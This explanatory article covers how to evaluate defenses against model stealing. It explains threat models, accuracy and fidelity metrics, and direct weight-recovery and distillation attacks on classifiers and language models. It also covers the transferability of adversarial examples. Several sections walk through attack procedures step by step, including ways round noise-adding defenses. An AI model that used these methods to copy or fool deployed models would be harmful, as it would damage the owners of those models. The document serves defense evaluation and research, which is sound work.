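# Threat models and success metrics for evaluating model stealing defenses

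## Victim, attacker and defense: what an evaluation has to specify

Model stealing, also called model extraction, is copying a machine learning model by sending it inputs and reading its answers, without seeing inside it. Many companies sell access to a model through an application programming interface (API), often charging per query, without revealing the parameters learned in training. But each query and its answer form a labelled training example, and someone who collects enough of them can train a second model to answer in much the same way. The company's model is called the victim model and the copy is called the substitute model.

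*I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023), a survey of more than 100 papers on attacks and defenses, gives two motives for stealing a model. Some attackers want to use the model without its fees and daily caps. Others want a copy on their own machines so they can search freely for inputs that fool it, then try the same inputs on the victim. An attacker with access to the hardware can use other methods, such as inferring a model's structure from its power draw, but researchers usually assume that an attacker can only query a model sold as a service.

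A defense is anything the owner does to make the copy worse, more expensive or easier to detect. An evaluator can test one by stealing the model with the defense off, stealing it again with the defense on, and comparing the copies. But the evaluator has to make many choices about how to steal the model, and the same defense can pass or fail depending on those choices.

### A small theft, step by step

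Take a victim that reads handwritten digits. An image goes in and one of ten classes comes out. The attack runs as follows.

1. The attacker collects images. Handwritten digits are best, but unrelated photographs or computer-generated images can also serve. They need no labels, since the victim will supply those.
2. The attacker sends the images to the API, one query each.
3. The attacker records every answer next to the image that produced it.
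4. The attacker trains the substitute on these pairs, treating the victim's answers as if they were the truth.

Some attackers repeat the loop several times, using the half-trained substitute to pick the next images. Finally, the substitute is tested on fresh images, usually for accuracy, the share it gets right, and fidelity, the share on which it agrees with the victim, whether or not the victim is right. Some papers call the victim the target, oracle or mentor, and the substitute a clone, knockoff or student. The term "extraction accuracy" can be confusing, because Oliynyk and colleagues found it used for what most authors call fidelity.

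What the attacker records in step 3 depends on how much the API returns. A hard label is the top class alone, such as "2" for an image of a 2. A soft label is the full list of ten probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, give the example of two handwritten 2s. The classifier gives the first a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7, and swaps these figures for the second. Both images have the same hard label, but their soft labels also show which 2 looks more like a 3 and which looks more like a 7.

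Probabilities that small have almost no effect on ordinary training, so Hinton and colleagues magnify them. A classifier computes a raw score $z_i$ for each class and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The "temperature" $T$ is normally 1, and a higher value flattens the distribution. An attacker never sees the raw scores but can get the same effect by raising each released probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results to sum to one. At $T = 20$, the 3 in the example has about half the weight of the 2, and the 7 has a little over a third. If the API rounds its probabilities to two decimals, the 3 and the 7 both get zero and remain at zero at any temperature, so the soft label for this image contains no more information than the hard one.

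Hinton and colleagues tested how much a small network can learn from a large one's soft labels. In their digit experiments, the large network made 67 errors on the test set. The small network made 146 errors when trained without soft labels, but 74 when it also had to match the large network's soft labels. They then removed every 3 from the small network's training images, and it still recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test set once they had adjusted a single parameter to suit that set. They owned both networks and had the original training images and true labels, so these figures show what soft labels can transmit under good conditions and probably overstate what an outsider would achieve.

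### When the victim is a language model

With a language model the loop keeps its shape. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, divide it into acquiring queries, interacting with the victim, training the substitute and evaluating the result. But the answer is now text. The model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over its whole vocabulary, and the user sees only the token drawn. A paragraph of text is in effect a long string of hard labels. The counterpart of the soft label is the list of token probabilities, which many providers have restricted because of the risk of theft, according to Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*

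Text makes up for some of that loss. A worked solution to a math problem contains the steps as well as the result, so the substitute can learn how to break a problem down. Because answers are sampled, the same prompt may also bring a different answer the second time, which gives the attacker a reason to ask again. The attacker usually starts from an openly available model that already writes fluently and solves many of the test problems, so a good score for the substitute is not in itself evidence of theft.

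This kind of copying is called distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Hinton and colleagues introduced the term for compressing a model one already owns. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes distillation as a routine way to make smaller and cheaper versions of one's own models, and accuses three rival laboratories of using it on the company's model Claude without permission. The training step is the same in both cases. This is a problem for defenders because an answer that helps train a thief's model is often the same answer an honest customer wanted.

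### What the owner can do

Some defenses change the victim's outputs. The owner might round the probabilities (an early idea that its own proposers thought unpromising), add noise designed to misdirect the substitute's training, or strip the reasoning from a language model's answer. The clean output is what the victim would have returned without the defense, and the released output is what the user sees.

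Other defenses detect suspicious queries and leave the model's answers unchanged, at least until they flag something. PRADA, a detector for image classifiers, checks whether the distances between a user's queries depart from a normal distribution. Because single prompts can look harmless, Anthropic also looks for coordinated activity across many accounts.

A third approach is to mark the outputs so that the owner can recognize a copy later. The owner plants a statistical pattern in the text, or a few deliberately odd answers, which a substitute trained on the outputs should inherit. Related methods plant nothing and look for traits that a copy picks up anyway. These methods can flag models that were not stolen. One of them tests whether a suspect model has learned from the owner's training data, and Oliynyk and colleagues report that it flagged an independently trained model because its training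 data came from the same distribution.

These approaches have different criteria for success. Changing the victim's outputs succeeds if it makes the substitute worse, a detector succeeds if it flags attackers but not customers, and a mark succeeds if it survives training and does not appear in unrelated models. Liu and colleagues, who compared ten defenses, chose not to combine the measurements into one score because a substitute can work well and still carry the mark, or work poorly without it. Success can also be partial. An owner may be satisfied if a copy disagrees with the victim too often to be useful.

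### The form of a defense claim

A checkable claim has roughly this form: the defense lowers metric M from m₁ to m₂ against attacker A, who has query budget Q and knowledge K, and reduces the model's utility by U. M might be the share of attacks that a detector misses, or the share of stolen copies that the owner fails to recognize by their watermark.

*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) specifies every term of its evaluation. It tested nine settings of output-changing defenses for language models, and the one with the largest effect released only the result of each answer, without the reasoning.

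| Term | What it fixes | Value in Jiang's test |
|---|---|---|
| A | The attacker's goal, data, starting model and method | Fine-tunes an open 7-billion-parameter model on the released answers, with no filtering |
| Q | The number of calls to the victim | 10,000 prompts, each sent once |
| K | What the attacker knows about the defense | Nothing that changes the attack |
| M | The measure of a successful copy | Share of 500 competition math problems solved (MATH-500) |
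| m₁, m₂ | The substitute's score without and with the defense | 67.8% and 31.4% |
| U | What legitimate users lose | The victim's own score on the same problems falls from 78.4% to 12.6% |

The claim is not definite unless every entry is specified. Without M, a reader might suppose that the defense protects the model in general, even though the substitute's score on a programming benchmark rose from 91.5% to 93.9%. That rise, about four problems out of 164, is most likely noise, but it shows no sign of protection. Depending on which skill the attacker wanted, the same experiment supports the claim that the defense halves the value of the theft or the claim that it does nothing.

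Without m₁, the 31.4% could be a major success or irrelevant. It also needs to be compared with the open model's score before distillation. Jiang notes that the open model did better than 31.4% on these problems before any distillation, so training on the stripped answers made it worse. A sensible attacker would discard the copy and keep the original. The defense therefore reduced that attacker's score by at most the gap between 67.8% and the open model's own score, which is smaller than the 36 points in the table.

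An evaluation that leaves out U would count switching the service off as a successful defense, because that stops all theft. The defense here weakened the service so much that it solved fewer than half as many math problems as the copy stolen from it. A drop that large is a little odd. Jiang attributes it to the loss of the reasoning, but the defense acts after the victim has finished its answer, so removing the reasoning should leave the final result and the score unchanged. The stripping step may also have removed many of the final results. If so, both m₂ and U measure a cruder defense than "removing the reasoning" suggests.

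A, Q and K matter because attackers can change their behavior. Jiang's attacker trains on whatever it receives. An attacker determined to get the math skill could instead train the substitute to write its own reasoning towards the released results, which Jiang suggests but did not try, and the table does not give m₂ for that attacker. Libon and colleagues measured the effect of Q on antidistillation sampling, a defense that nudges a language model towards tokens expected to harm a substitute. They found that changing the query budget alone could change the degradation in the substitute's accuracy from 40% to only a few percent. For K, the survey by Oliynyk and colleagues describes a defense that added random noise to answers near the boundary between two classes. Other researchers broke it by sending the same input many times and using the varying answers to recover the clean output. The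 defense would have looked sound if tested only against an attacker who was unaware of the noise and sent each input once.

Jiang points out that a defense that fails against a naive attacker will also fail against a better one, who can always use the naive method. Success against a naive attacker doesn't show that the defense would stop a better one. In Jiang's study, 26 of the 27 combinations of defense and benchmark showed little or no protection. For the pair of models tested, those 26 results are more likely to hold against a better attacker than the one success is.

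### What papers leave out

Most published work does not give a full specification. In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) tabulated the threat models (what the attacker wants, knows and can do) in 47 papers on stealing image classifiers, and had to infer most of them from the experiments. Only a small fraction of the papers defined a threat model, and some of those reported experiments that did not follow it. An earlier survey by Oliynyk and colleagues found a similar gap in reports of efficiency. In many cases authors did not report either the number of queries or the size of the victim model, so readers could not tell how efficient the attack was for a model of that size.

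Both surveys counted attack papers. There is less evidence about defense papers, but it supports the same conclusion. Libon and colleagues list seven works on output-changing defenses for language models and find that all of them assume essentially the same attacker, one who sends each prompt once and trains on the answers without cleaning them up. Jiang's work, one of the seven, states this assumption explicitly. In most of the others, the attacker is implicit and follows from the size of the benchmark. Gaps in the attack literature also affect defense evaluations, because evaluators usually take their attacker from a published attack and leave unspecified whatever that paper did. Oliynyk and colleagues call for general guidelines on evaluating defenses, like those that already exist for research on adversarial examples.

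The choices depend on one another, which suggests an order for making them. The attacker's goal comes first because it determines M. Someone who wants a cheap working product needs accuracy, while someone preparing a further attack needs a copy that fails on the same inputs as the victim. Next come the attacker's data, the form of the answers and the starting model, then the query budget and the interface, meaning what the service lets a user send and what it returns. The last part of the attacker's description is what they know about the defense. It is worth measuring how much the defense harms service for users only after these choices are made, and at the same strength setting that produced m₂, since most defenses can be turned up or down. For language models, scoring the copy takes extra work because two texts can agree in substance without sharing a sentence. The baselines and the verdict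 come last, when it is clear what this attacker could have had without stealing anything.

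## Deciding what counts as theft: accuracy, fidelity and exact copying

The attacker's goal determines the metric M in a defense claim. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes theft, where the attacker wants a cheap working model, from reconnaissance, where the attacker is preparing a further attack.

Whether a thief wants to copy the victim's mistakes depends on the thief's goal. Suppose a spam filter wrongly lets through a certain kind of message. A thief who plans to sell a filter would prefer a copy without that flaw, but a spammer studying the filter needs a copy that has it, because the spammer is looking for such flaws.

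Jagielski and colleagues turn these motives into three goals, which run from the easiest to the hardest:

- Task accuracy: the copy gives the right answer as often as possible on the victim's task. It may do better than the victim.
- Fidelity: the copy gives the victim's answer as often as possible on some chosen kind of input, including where the victim is wrong.
- Functional equivalence: the copy gives the victim's output on every possible input, including inputs nobody would ever send.

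*In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'* (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020) illustrates the goals with a victim model that separates crosses from dots with a straight line, leaving two crosses and two dots on the wrong side. One copy's line has a slightly different angle but keeps every point on the same side as the victim's does. This copy has perfect fidelity on those points, but it isn't functionally equivalent because the two models would classify a new point between the lines differently. Another copy's line puts every point on the correct side, so it is more accurate than the victim but disagrees with it on four points. The thief would choose this second copy, and the reconnaissance attacker would choose the first.

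An attacker who sees only inputs and outputs cannot recover the victim's exact weights. Many networks are built from ReLUs, units that pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero otherwise. Doubling all the weights going into a ReLU and halving all those coming out leaves the network's output the same for every input. The attacker can at best find one of the many networks that behave identically to the victim's.

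A defense can work against one goal and fail against another, so Jagielski and Papernot argue that a defender has to decide which kind of extraction to prevent. *RADEP* (2025), which proposes a defense framework, allows for both motives and judges attacks by both accuracy and fidelity. Oliynyk and colleagues compared 47 attack papers and found no metric that all of them reported.

### The formulas

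Let $v(x)$ be the victim's top class for an input $x$, let $s(x)$ be the substitute's, and let $y$ be the true label. Over $N$ test inputs,

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[s(x_i) = y_i] \qquad \text{Fidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[s(x_i) = v(x_i)]$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The only difference is the reference. Accuracy requires true labels. Fidelity requires only the victim's answers, so an evaluator can compute it on any input at all, even random noise that has no true label.

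A copy is functionally equivalent to the original model if its fidelity is 100% on every possible set of inputs. Sampling inputs cannot confirm this, and Jagielski and colleagues prove that deciding whether two networks are equivalent is NP-hard even with access to both sets of weights, so no efficient general test is known. In practice, researchers measure fidelity on a finite set of inputs and report how close it is to 100%.

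This form of fidelity compares only the top classes and ignores the victim's confidence. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) also compared the two models' class probabilities, using half the sum of the absolute differences. This stricter comparison suits an attacker who wants to find out whether a certain record was in the training data, because such attacks rely on the model's confidence. For a victim that returns text, even the top-class comparison needs a replacement, because two answers can mean the same thing in different words.

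### How far accuracy determines fidelity

Suppose the victim is right on a share $A$ of the test inputs and the copy on a share $B$. These two accuracies limit the fidelity but don't determine it. For example, if there are 1,000 test images, with $A = 0.90$ and $B = 0.88$, the victim gets 900 right and the copy gets 880.

Fidelity is lowest, at 78%, if the two models never err on the same image. The victim's 100 mistakes and the copy's 120 then fall on 220 different images out of 1,000, and the models disagree on all of them. On the other 780, both are right. Fidelity can't go lower, because the models can disagree only on images that at least one of them gets wrong, and there are at most 220 of those.

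Fidelity is highest if the copy repeats all 100 of the victim's mistakes, with the same wrong labels, and adds 20 of its own. The models then disagree on only those 20 images. They can't disagree on fewer, because the victim has 20 more right answers than the copy and so must be right on at least 20 images that the copy gets wrong.

Fidelity can therefore lie anywhere from 0.78 to 0.98. In general,

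$$\max(0,\; A + B - 1) \;\le\; \text{Fidelity} \;\le\; 1 - |A - B|.$$

A defense could move a copy from the top of this range to the bottom without changing its accuracy. An evaluation that reported only fidelity would show a 20-point drop, even though the thief would still have a model that is right 88% of the time. But a large drop in accuracy always lowers fidelity too. If the copy's accuracy falls to 0.50, its fidelity to this victim is at most 0.60.

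When the accuracies of the victim and the copy, $A$ and $B$, sum to at least 1, the width of the range of possible fidelity is twice the error rate of the better model. If the victim is right 99% of the time and the copy is no better, the range is at most two percentage points wide. Accuracy and fidelity on ordinary test data are then almost the same measurement, so an evaluator worried about reconnaissance needs test inputs on which the victim makes more errors.

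For reconnaissance, the more useful number is the share of test inputs on which the copy repeats a mistake of the victim's, wrong label included. Call it $R$. Few papers need to report it separately, because accuracy and fidelity already constrain it. The models agree where both are right and where they make the same mistake, so both are right on a share $F - R$, where $F$ is the fidelity. That share can't exceed the smaller of $A$ and $B$. At least one model is right on a share $A + B - (F - R)$, and adding the shared mistakes to this can't give more than 1. Rearranging gives

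$$F - \min(A, B) \;\le\; R \;\le\; \frac{F - (A + B - 1)}{2}.$$

An experiment by Jagielski and colleagues shows how loose the connection can be. Their victim classified small color photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard ten-class dataset, and was right on 95.75% of the test images. They copied it with 4,000 queries, using a training method that also learns from unlabeled images. The copy reached an accuracy of 93.29% and a fidelity of 93.99%. By the inequality above, it repeated the victim's mistakes on between 0.7% and 2.5% of the images. (These limits are approximate because the scores summarize several runs.) The victim was wrong on 4.25%, so the copy reproduced between about a sixth and three fifths of its mistakes. A copy with 94% fidelity may therefore lack most of the victim's mistakes, which are what a reconnaissance attacker wants.

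Good models also agree with each other without any theft, because both are usually right. Jagielski and colleagues tested this with a second, much larger victim, trained on a billion Instagram images. They trained one network on the public labels of ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs, without querying the victim. Its fidelity to the victim was 95.11%, on a looser measure based on the top five classes. Training the same network on the victim's answers to those photographs raised this to 96.24%. Querying the victim therefore added only about one percentage point of fidelity, and anyone who saw only the second figure would greatly overestimate the effect of the theft.

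### Why a retrained copy falls short of 100%

Part of the remaining gap between the victim and a copy trained on its answers comes from chance, so more queries may not close it. Training starts from random weights and takes the examples in a random order. Even with both fixed, a graphics processor may add numbers in a different order on each run, which changes the rounding. As a result, two runs of the same training procedure can produce networks that disagree on many inputs.

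Jagielski and colleagues measured this on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small grayscale images of clothing. They gave the attacker the victim's training images and complete training recipe, far more than a real attacker would have, and repeated each run ten times. Copies trained with a different random start and a different order of examples agreed with the victim on 93.4% of the test images. Agreement rose to only 93.7% when the copies used the victim's start and order, which left only the variation from the hardware. Test accuracy was about 90%. If that holds for both victim and copies, the copies repeated between a third and two thirds of the victim's mistakes.

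Later authors cite this figure as the limit for attacks based on training. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (Foerster, Mullins and colleagues, 2024), for example, gives 93.4% as the maximum fidelity for an attacker with full access to the training data and settings. But the figure was measured on one dataset and one kind of victim, and the original paper also reports higher scores. A copy trained with 4,000 queries reached 97.61% fidelity to a classifier for photographed house numbers. That classifier was right 97.36% of the time, so the copy had fewer mistakes to reproduce.

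An evaluator who wants a ceiling on fidelity should measure it for the specific victim, by labeling the original training data with the victim and running the original training recipe on it several times. If the resulting copies agree with the victim on 95% of the test inputs and an ordinary attacker's copy agrees on 90%, at most five points of the attacker's ten-point shortfall can be credited to the defense, because even the copies trained on the original data fall five points short.

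### Recovering the weights directly

Jagielski and colleagues designed an attack that avoids the randomness of training because it doesn't train a model. It works on a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs, and it needs the raw scores that the network computes before turning them into probabilities.

1. The attacker sends inputs that lie along a straight line and records the scores. The scores change at a constant rate until some unit switches on or off, and there the slope changes.
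2. At each of these points the attacker measures the slope on both sides, in every input direction. The difference comes from the one unit that switched, and it gives that unit's incoming weights up to a common scale and sign.
3. A few more queries, each designed to change the input to a single unit, settle the signs.
4. With the first layer known, the rest of the network is a linear function, which the attacker finds by least squares.

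For networks trained on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, the copies agreed with the victim on all 10,000 test images when the network had 12,500 to 50,000 parameters. At 100,000 parameters, they disagreed on two images. The attack took about 150,000 queries for the 12,500-parameter network and 1.2 million for the 100,000-parameter network. A hybrid version, which uses some training to correct errors in the recovered weights, reached 100% agreement at 100,000 parameters and 99.31% at 400,000.

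The direct recovery attack depends on 64-bit precision in the scores. Jagielski and colleagues report that each of several simple measures breaks it, including perturbing the probabilities and returning only the top class. Any defense that alters the output is therefore likely to stop this attack, which makes it too easy to be the only test of such a defense. Stopping it is also weak evidence about how the defense handles retraining attacks, which the same measures only make less effective.

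Extending the method to deeper networks took several years. According to Foerster and colleagues, early attempts had to search exhaustively over the signs of a layer's units, so the time doubled with each added unit. A later method avoided this search. Foerster and colleagues combined the two approaches and extracted a digit classifier with two hidden layers and 16,721 parameters in 98 minutes, down from at least 150. They also found that some of the speedups reported in earlier papers came from unfair comparisons, such as comparing a network trained on random data with one trained on a standard benchmark.

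Direct recovery no longer needs the scores. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) reconstructed trained networks with four and six hidden layers of 16 units each from the top class alone. The attack traces the boundary between two classes and looks for bends, which occur where a unit switches on or off. It recovered every unit except those that were never or almost never active.

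The attack took about 5 billion queries for each four-layer network and about 106 billion for each six-layer one. At $0.0001 per prediction, the price Amazon charged when Tramèr and colleagues tested its service, stealing a four-layer network with fewer than 14,000 parameters would cost over $500,000. The attacker must also know the network's architecture and be able to send arbitrary real numbers as inputs, which a service that accepts only ordinary image files would not allow.

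Most image classifiers are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) also describes 2026 attacks on these networks. If the network uses max pooling, a common way of shrinking the image between layers, the attacks still require raw outputs, and exact copying from labels alone is an open problem. Hiding the probabilities therefore doesn't make exact copying impossible in principle, but retraining is still the attack that matters for a classifier of realistic size behind a paid API.

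### Which inputs to test on

Ito and colleagues measured agreement on 100,000 random noise inputs, and it ranged from 98.48% to 100%. The lowest score is for a network in which they had recovered every active unit almost perfectly. They suggest numerical errors as one possible cause. Another possible cause is the units they didn't recover because those units are active on at most 1% of noise inputs. These units could well be active on real handwritten digits, so agreement on digits may be higher or lower than on noise.

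A copied model's fidelity to the original can differ greatly between sets of inputs. Tramèr and colleagues measured it on held-out data from the same source as the training data and on inputs drawn uniformly from the whole input space. Both measures are fidelity, although they call them extraction accuracy. The table shows some of their results next to those for the Fashion-MNIST copies that Jagielski and colleagues trained.

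| Victim and attack | Agreement on natural test data | Agreement on uniform random inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing classifier, copied by retraining (Jagielski and colleagues) | 93.4% | 60.2% |
| Small neural network, 1,112 queries (Tramèr and colleagues) | 98.17% | 94.32% |
| The same network, 11,125 queries | 99.96% | 99.99% |
| Decision tree for a survey about steak | 92.45% | 86.40% |
| Decision tree for spam | 87.20% | 100.00% |

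Random inputs are usually the harder test, since a copy trained on natural data has seen nothing like them. The spam tree is an exception, because its copy appeared perfect on random inputs but disagreed with the victim on about one real email in eight. A decision tree sorts inputs into compartments by a series of tests, and the basic version of the attack by Tramèr and colleagues could miss compartments that gave the same output. The missed compartments in the spam tree probably contained many real emails but took up such a tiny part of the input space that random inputs almost never landed there.

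The attacker's goal should also decide which inputs to test on. A thief will use the copy on natural inputs, so the test data should be natural too. An attacker who wants to fool the victim cares about slightly altered inputs, and ultimately about whether inputs that fool the copy also fool the victim. On altered images made to fool the victim, the clothing copies agreed with it only 67.1% of the time. For an attacker who wants to identify training records, Jagielski and colleagues recommend natural data with the outliers left in. Random inputs are most useful for checking a claim of functional equivalence, where a disagreement on any input counts against the copy.

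Fidelity measured on random inputs can also be misleadingly high. If the victim assigns 95% of them to one class, a "copy" that always outputs that class has 95% fidelity. An evaluator can rule this out by reporting how the victim's answers are distributed across the classes.

The test set has to be the same with the defense off and on. Oliynyk and colleagues require the same when comparing attacks, because accuracy and fidelity are comparable only on the same test data. *Extracting Cloud-based Model with Prior Knowledge* (2023) defines a successful attack as one that reaches a fidelity of at least $t$ on a given validation set within $q$ queries. Under that definition, changing the validation set can turn a failed attack into a successful one even if the copy stays the same.

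### Fidelity to clean or released outputs

When a defense is active, fidelity can be measured against the victim's clean output or the output it releases. The two measurements are identical if the defense changes the probabilities but never the top class. *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations* (2018) measures agreement against the original model, which makes no difference because its defense is of this kind. If a defense sometimes changes the top class, the evaluator has to choose which output to compare against.

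Defense papers don't always make clear whether fidelity compares the copy with the victim as trained or with the victim as the attacker queried it. *RADEP* defines fidelity as how far the victim and the copy agree on the same inputs, which fits either reading. *DivQAT* (2025), which defends compressed image classifiers, counts mismatches between victim and copy and likens this to using the predictions of "the attacked victim" as true labels. That phrase is also ambiguous, although the paper separates clean from perturbed probabilities when it measures how much the defense distorts them. Clear notation would fix this, as in *ModelGuard* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2024), which uses separate symbols for the clean prediction, the perturbed prediction and the attacker's attempt to recover the clean one.

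Two invented cases show how much the choice can matter. In the first, the defense replaces the top class with a random wrong one on 20% of queries, choosing a new one each time. The attacker has enough queries for the errors to average out in training, so the copy gives the clean answer on every test image. Its fidelity is 100% when measured against the clean outputs but about 80% against the released outputs, because no copy can predict the random replacements. An evaluator who used the released outputs would report that the defense reduced fidelity by 20 points, even though it had no effect on the copy.

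In the second case, the defense gives wrong answers on a fixed 20% of inputs, always the same wrong answer for a given input, and the copy learns this pattern perfectly. The copy's fidelity is 100% to the released outputs and 80% to the clean ones. Measured against the released outputs, the defense has achieved nothing. Whether that is fair depends on the attacker. The 100% figure understates the protection against a thief, whose copy can be much less accurate than the model the owner trained. It is the right figure for someone who plans to attack the live service, because they have an exact copy of that service, including its wrong answers. The defense also gives those wrong answers to every paying customer.

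The two versions of fidelity can differ by no more than the share of test inputs on which the defense changes the top class, because they count the same matches on all other inputs. *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) reports tests of label-only attacks against two defenses that left about 99% of the outputs unchanged, so the choice of version could move fidelity by only about one point in those tests. If a defense changes 20% of the labels, the gap could reach 20 points, and readers need to know which version the paper used.

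Fidelity to the clean outputs is the better default for comparing $m_1$ and $m_2$. With the defense off, released and clean outputs are the same, so $m_1$ is always fidelity to the clean victim. If $m_2$ is fidelity to the released outputs, the difference between $m_1$ and $m_2$ combines changes in the copy with changes in the victim. An evaluator concerned about attacks on the live service can also report fidelity to the released outputs. If the defense is random, the evaluator should report that figure with the best score any copy could get, which was 80% in the first case above. An outside auditor who can only query the defended service has to get the clean outputs from the owner.

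## Measuring whether adversarial examples transfer

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a model gets it wrong, although a person would hardly notice the change. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) shows two pictures of a stop sign that look the same to a person, one of which a neural network classifies as a yield sign. An attacker whose goal is reconnaissance wants to make such inputs for the victim. Transferability measures how much the substitute helps. It is the share of adversarial examples made to fool the substitute that also fool the victim.

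The standard ways of making adversarial examples use the model's gradient, which shows how the model's error would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. Computing the gradient requires the model's weights, which the attacker has for the substitute but not for the victim. If the boundaries between classes are similar in the two models, a change that pushes an image across the substitute's boundary will often push it across the victim's too. The attacker searches for these changes on their own machine, so a detector that monitors queries to the victim can't detect the search.

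Papernot and colleagues tried this on a digit classifier that MetaMind, an online service, had trained for them and that returned only hard labels. They started with 150 images of digits and generated more queries by altering those images in directions that changed the substitute's output. The substitute classified 81.20% of test digits correctly, compared with about 95% for the victim, but the victim misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples made with the substitute. A second substitute, which started from 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad, was only 67.00% accurate and so of little use as a digit classifier, but the victim still misclassified 78.72% of the adversarial examples made with it.

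### The procedure and its denominator

1. Choose test images that the victim classifies correctly. Use the same images with the defense off and on.
2. Alter each image, using the substitute's gradient, until the substitute gets it wrong. No pixel may change by more than a fixed limit, $\varepsilon$.
3. Send the altered images to the victim.
4. Count how many the victim now gets wrong.

The first step excludes the victim's ordinary mistakes from the count. Papernot and colleagues altered all 10,000 test digits, and a victim with 95% accuracy would misclassify about 500 of them even without the alterations. A defense that sometimes changes the top class causes a similar problem, so the evaluator should also send the unaltered images and report how many get a wrong label.

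Papers differ on what to divide the count by. Let $N$ be the number of images chosen in the first step, $F$ the number whose altered version fools the substitute, and $B$ the number whose altered version fools both models. The definition that Oliynyk and colleagues give corresponds to

$$\text{Transferability} = \frac{B}{F}.$$

Papernot and colleagues instead divide by the number of images they altered, which gives roughly $B/N$. Suppose $N$ is 1,000. With the defense off, 900 altered images fool the substitute, and 630 of those also fool the victim. With the defense on, 300 fool the substitute and 210 of those also fool the victim. Transferability is 70% both times, but $B/N$ falls from 63% to 21%. Transferability suits an attacker who can choose from many images and send only those that fooled the substitute, while $B/N$ suits one who needs a particular image to work. The two measures are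 almost equal when nearly every altered image fools the substitute, so an evaluator should report $F$ as well.

The stopping rule also affects the transfer rate, because an image that has only just crossed the substitute's decision boundary may not have crossed the victim's. Papernot and colleagues changed one crafting method, which originally stopped at the first success, so that it continued until it had altered a fixed share of the pixels. Raising that share from about 7% to 29% raised the average transfer rate from 14.70% to 55.53%.

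An untargeted example succeeds if the victim gives any wrong class, while a targeted one succeeds only if the victim gives the class the attacker chose. Untargeted success is much easier to achieve. In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) added random noise to digits as a check, which produced 7.5% untargeted success but only 1.0% targeted success. Untargeted success can also come from degrading the image until the victim defaults to one or a few classes. As Papernot and colleagues increased $\varepsilon$, their victim began to classify most of the altered digits as 4s or 8s. The wrong answers among these count as untargeted successes, even though the attacker did not control which class the victim gave.

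### Why published scores are not comparable

Most papers craft their examples with one of two methods. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

Here $L$ is the substitute's error on the image $x$. FGSM moves every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction given by the sign of the gradient $\nabla_x L$. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each one, and pulls the image back whenever a step takes it beyond the limit. The basic iterative method (BIM) also repeats FGSM in small steps.

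Oliynyk and colleagues collected the settings of 12 model stealing papers that reported transferability:

| Crafting method | Papers | Maximum perturbations used |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM only | 4 | 0.03 to 0.25 |
| PGD only | 4 | 0.03 to 0.5 |
| FGSM and PGD | 2 | 0.01 to 0.15 |
| FGSM, BIM and PGD | 1 | 0.03 and 0.13 |
| FGSM and one other method | 1 | 0.05 to 0.90 |

They conclude that these scores can't be used to compare attacks, because the crafting settings may affect the score more than the stealing method does. Juuti and colleagues demonstrated this directly by taking substitutes from a single attack on a digit classifier, keeping $\varepsilon$ at about 0.25, and changing only the crafting method. FGSM fooled the victim 24.4% of the time, an iterative version 57.4%, and an iterative version with momentum (which carries over part of each previous step) 40.6%. For targeted examples the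 momentum version was best, at 17.0%, so the ranking of methods also depends on whether the examples are targeted. The table by Oliynyk and colleagues lists this paper under FGSM alone, but the paper's main results use the iterative versions, so practice varies more than the table shows.

Matching $\varepsilon$ across papers isn't enough either. Papernot and colleagues point out that their traffic sign images have 3,072 values and their digit images have 784, so the same $\varepsilon$ allows almost four times as much total change to a sign. The pixel scale also matters, because a change of 0.1 is twice as large on a scale from 0 to 1 as on one from −1 to 1.

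A large perturbation can hide the effect of a defense, because almost any attack fools the victim once it damages the image enough. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, an attacker who may change every pixel by 0.5 can turn any image into the same flat gray. Papernot and colleagues compared two versions of their attack that differed only in how far each new query moved from an earlier one. At $\varepsilon = 0.25$, transferability was 10.82% for the worse version and 22.35% for the better one. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, it was 82.07% and 85.22%. A defense that halved transferability at the smaller setting could therefore look useless at the larger one.

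Juuti and colleagues stole a traffic sign classifier with several kinds of generated queries. Four of the resulting substitutes reached 100% untargeted success, so that metric could not distinguish them, although their agreement with the victim ranged from 26% to 51% and their targeted success from 52% to 76%. An evaluator can avoid this problem by testing several values of $\varepsilon$, including some at which the undefended copy scores well below 100%, and by reporting targeted success as well.

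### A control model that never queried the victim

Adversarial examples also transfer between independently trained models. Papernot and colleagues cite earlier work in which an attacker trained a model on independently collected data from the same population, and adversarial examples made for that model often fooled the target. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) found that examples also transfer between different kinds of model, such as neural networks and logistic regression. A high transfer rate alone is therefore not evidence that the attacker copied anything.

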